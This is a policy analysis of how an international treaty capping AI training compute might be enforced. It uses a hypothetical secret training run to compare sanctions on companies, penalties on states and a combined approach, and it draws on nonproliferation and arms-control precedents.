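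*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes penalizing both companies and their home states. Its draft treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Each state must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit, and must punish its own researchers for forbidden work. If a state fails to do so, a council initially made up of the United States and China can call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, the draft allows other states to sabotage or bomb the data centre involved.

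### A breach and a denial

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and a developer secretly starts a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit, on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed, the run passes the limit on its third day and finishes in about 29 days.

On the tenth day another state notices the building's power use and complains. The developer's government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. It answers on the fifteenth day, when the run is half finished, and says it knew nothing about it.

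That answer would not clear the government, which had a duty to prevent the run. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. Once the government finds the run, it must report and stop it. As under Resolution 1540, not knowing about the run would excuse the government more if it had been inspecting its data centres.

### In a small transit state

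Suppose first that the developer rents its data centre in a small transit state. Those who prefer company sanctions would put the developer on a sanctions list and forbid chipmakers, cloud companies and data-centre operators to serve it. The landlord would have to take the most urgent step, switching off the computers. It might do so within days for fear of losing its own chip supplies, much as Malaysia advised its data centres against serving Megaspeed a day after the American listing. A ban on new chips alone would not stop a run on chips already installed. Company sanctions would fail if the developer owns the building, or has already copied the model and can continue elsewhere through a front company.

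A state penalty would start by suspending all advanced chip exports to the country. Supplier governments would have to enforce the suspension, and much of the harm would fall on honest data centres. The installed chips would keep running, so the penalty would affect this run only if it pressured the home government into closing the site. The government could do so within days if chips matter to its economy and it knows where the site is. If it has no inspectors or doubts the accusation, the run could finish first.

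Under the combined approach, other states would name the site and ask the home government to cut the site's power and network connections at once, then admit inspectors. Chip deliveries would wait until the government complied. After that, the country would keep its access to chips and get help with inspections. The approach relies on the home government to act, but that government has the police and the legal authority to enter the building. The order matters because a warning gives the developer time to copy the model abroad. If the government spends its five days investigating before it cuts the connection, the approach may fail even though the government cooperated.

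In the earlier model of a home state's choice, this government has as much reason to act as Malaysia had. The combined approach is therefore most promising in a small state, if the government can find the building.

### In a great power with a veto

Now suppose the developer is in China or the United States, and its government denies that anything is wrong. Any sanction on the company would then have to come from abroad. A Chinese developer already needs an American licence for the best chips, so foreign governments would have little more to withhold apart from rented computing power and dollar payments. An American developer uses chips designed at home, but other countries control much of their production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced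 chipmaking machines.

Cutting off those supplies would affect a developer's next data centre, months or years later, but not stop a 29-day run. The cutoff would also be hard to aim at one company, since TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to many developers. The home government could supply the developer from other companies' stocks, as Russia supported its strategic firms after 2014.

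A penalty on a state would fail even sooner, because the draft treaty's council decides by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block both an inspection of its own site and a finding against itself. Either could also veto sanctions in the Security Council. Other governments could still impose their own tariffs or export bans, but the accused state could retaliate, as China did by restricting rare earth exports.

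In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) therefore assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties controlled one another's chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also relies on reputation, and proposes a continuous public assessment of each state's compliance. A bad assessment might make other states trust a government less in later negotiations, but it would come too late to stop the training run.

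Under the combined approach, the other great power would first present its evidence privately to the developer's home government and ask for a halt and a joint inspection. It would offer to keep limiting its own developers and perhaps to make no public accusation. If the home government refused, the other power could threaten to leave the agreement. The home government would have to stop the developer, which it could do in a day if its leaders chose to. The Russian government overruled Glavkosmos when it stood to gain more from space cooperation than from the Indian contract.

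This is the only one of the three approaches with much chance of stopping the run, but the threat of withdrawal is slow and dangerous. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. The run would have ended about three months before the withdrawal took effect, and withdrawal would free both countries to train larger models. A government that suspected its rival of wanting an excuse to leave might also refuse to admit anything.

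### Developers and weapons suppliers

Company sanctions suit frontier AI developers better than most weapons suppliers. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. They could also reach those companies' suppliers more easily, because many steps in chip production have only one to three manufacturers, while the nuclear goods that supplier states control each have between six and 59. Ocean Maritime Management could move its ships to new paper companies within months, but a developer cannot easily do the same with a huge data centre and hundreds of specialists.

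Competitors can still replace a developer. Finke cites an estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months. Stopping the leading company might therefore delay a given capability by less than a year, unless the same rule also stopped its competitors.

The companies that buy and rent out chips are much more like Iran's traders. Megaspeed needed money, a landlord and a supplier, and another company could find all three. Sanctions on one such buyer may raise a developer's costs, but lasting control depends on the governments that license the data centres. Owners are also easier to trace than locations, and while knowing the owner is enough to sanction a company, stopping a training run requires knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI connected 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips with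 the companies that own them, but that its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for just 15 percent of the chips.

Developers may also become harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the one in the invented case, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10,000 chips running for a month, training an equally capable one two years later would take about 1,100 chips for the same time. Partly for this reason, their draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

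The timing of a penalty matters more for AI models than for most weapons. An importer of missile parts usually needs further deliveries, so even a late sanction can hinder its programme. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect companies to release highly capable models in this way if governments continue to regulate lightly. A penalty after the release could deter other developers but would not undo the breach. The State Department's INKSNA penalties, which often came years after a shipment, would be far too slow.

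Technical measures might provide some extra time. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that encrypt a model during training so that it runs only on approved machines. They estimate that the necessary research would take one to five years, and the developer could still misuse the model on its own computers.

### Equal treatment

The United States has rarely had to punish its own companies for the kind of sale it penalizes abroad. Under an AI agreement, it would enforce a limit on the competitors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while those companies also had an interest in exceeding it. China would have the same conflict of interest over DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Washington sanctioned a Chinese developer for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run but only fined an American developer for the same violation, Beijing could reasonably say that the sanction was trade policy.

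Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² operations, wherever it takes place. Equal penalties would need similar rules, such as the same deadline for stopping a run and the same minimum loss of computing time. Even then, the burden would differ because the United States would give up a technological lead, a drawback Scher and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, latecomers complain that developed countries dominate the rule-making and raise everyone else's compliance costs.

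### Should the nonproliferation record guide AI policy?

The best reason to draw on the nonproliferation record is that many of the same institutions would enforce an AI agreement. The US Commerce Department already lists AI companies alongside missile suppliers, and chip traders can use the same front companies and unlisted subsidiaries. A government deciding whether to close a data centre weighs much the same considerations as one deciding whether to stop a shipment. Officials have decades of evidence from nonproliferation about how governments respond to that choice, and none from AI agreements.

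The strongest objection to using the nonproliferation record as a guide is that governments may have more reason to protect AI developers. Most firms in that record sold to other countries' weapons programmes, so their governments could stop the sales without giving up a weapon of their own. A frontier model can strengthen its home state's economy and armed forces, so a government that discovers a secret training run may prefer to protect the developer and keep the model. In that respect the developer is more like a national weapons laboratory than a trading company, and arms-control treaties may be a better guide.

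The dispute over New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, offers limited encouragement for penalizing states. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under the treaty in August 2022. The United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. In June 2023 the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other's sites to check, and Russia was still refusing talks in 2024.
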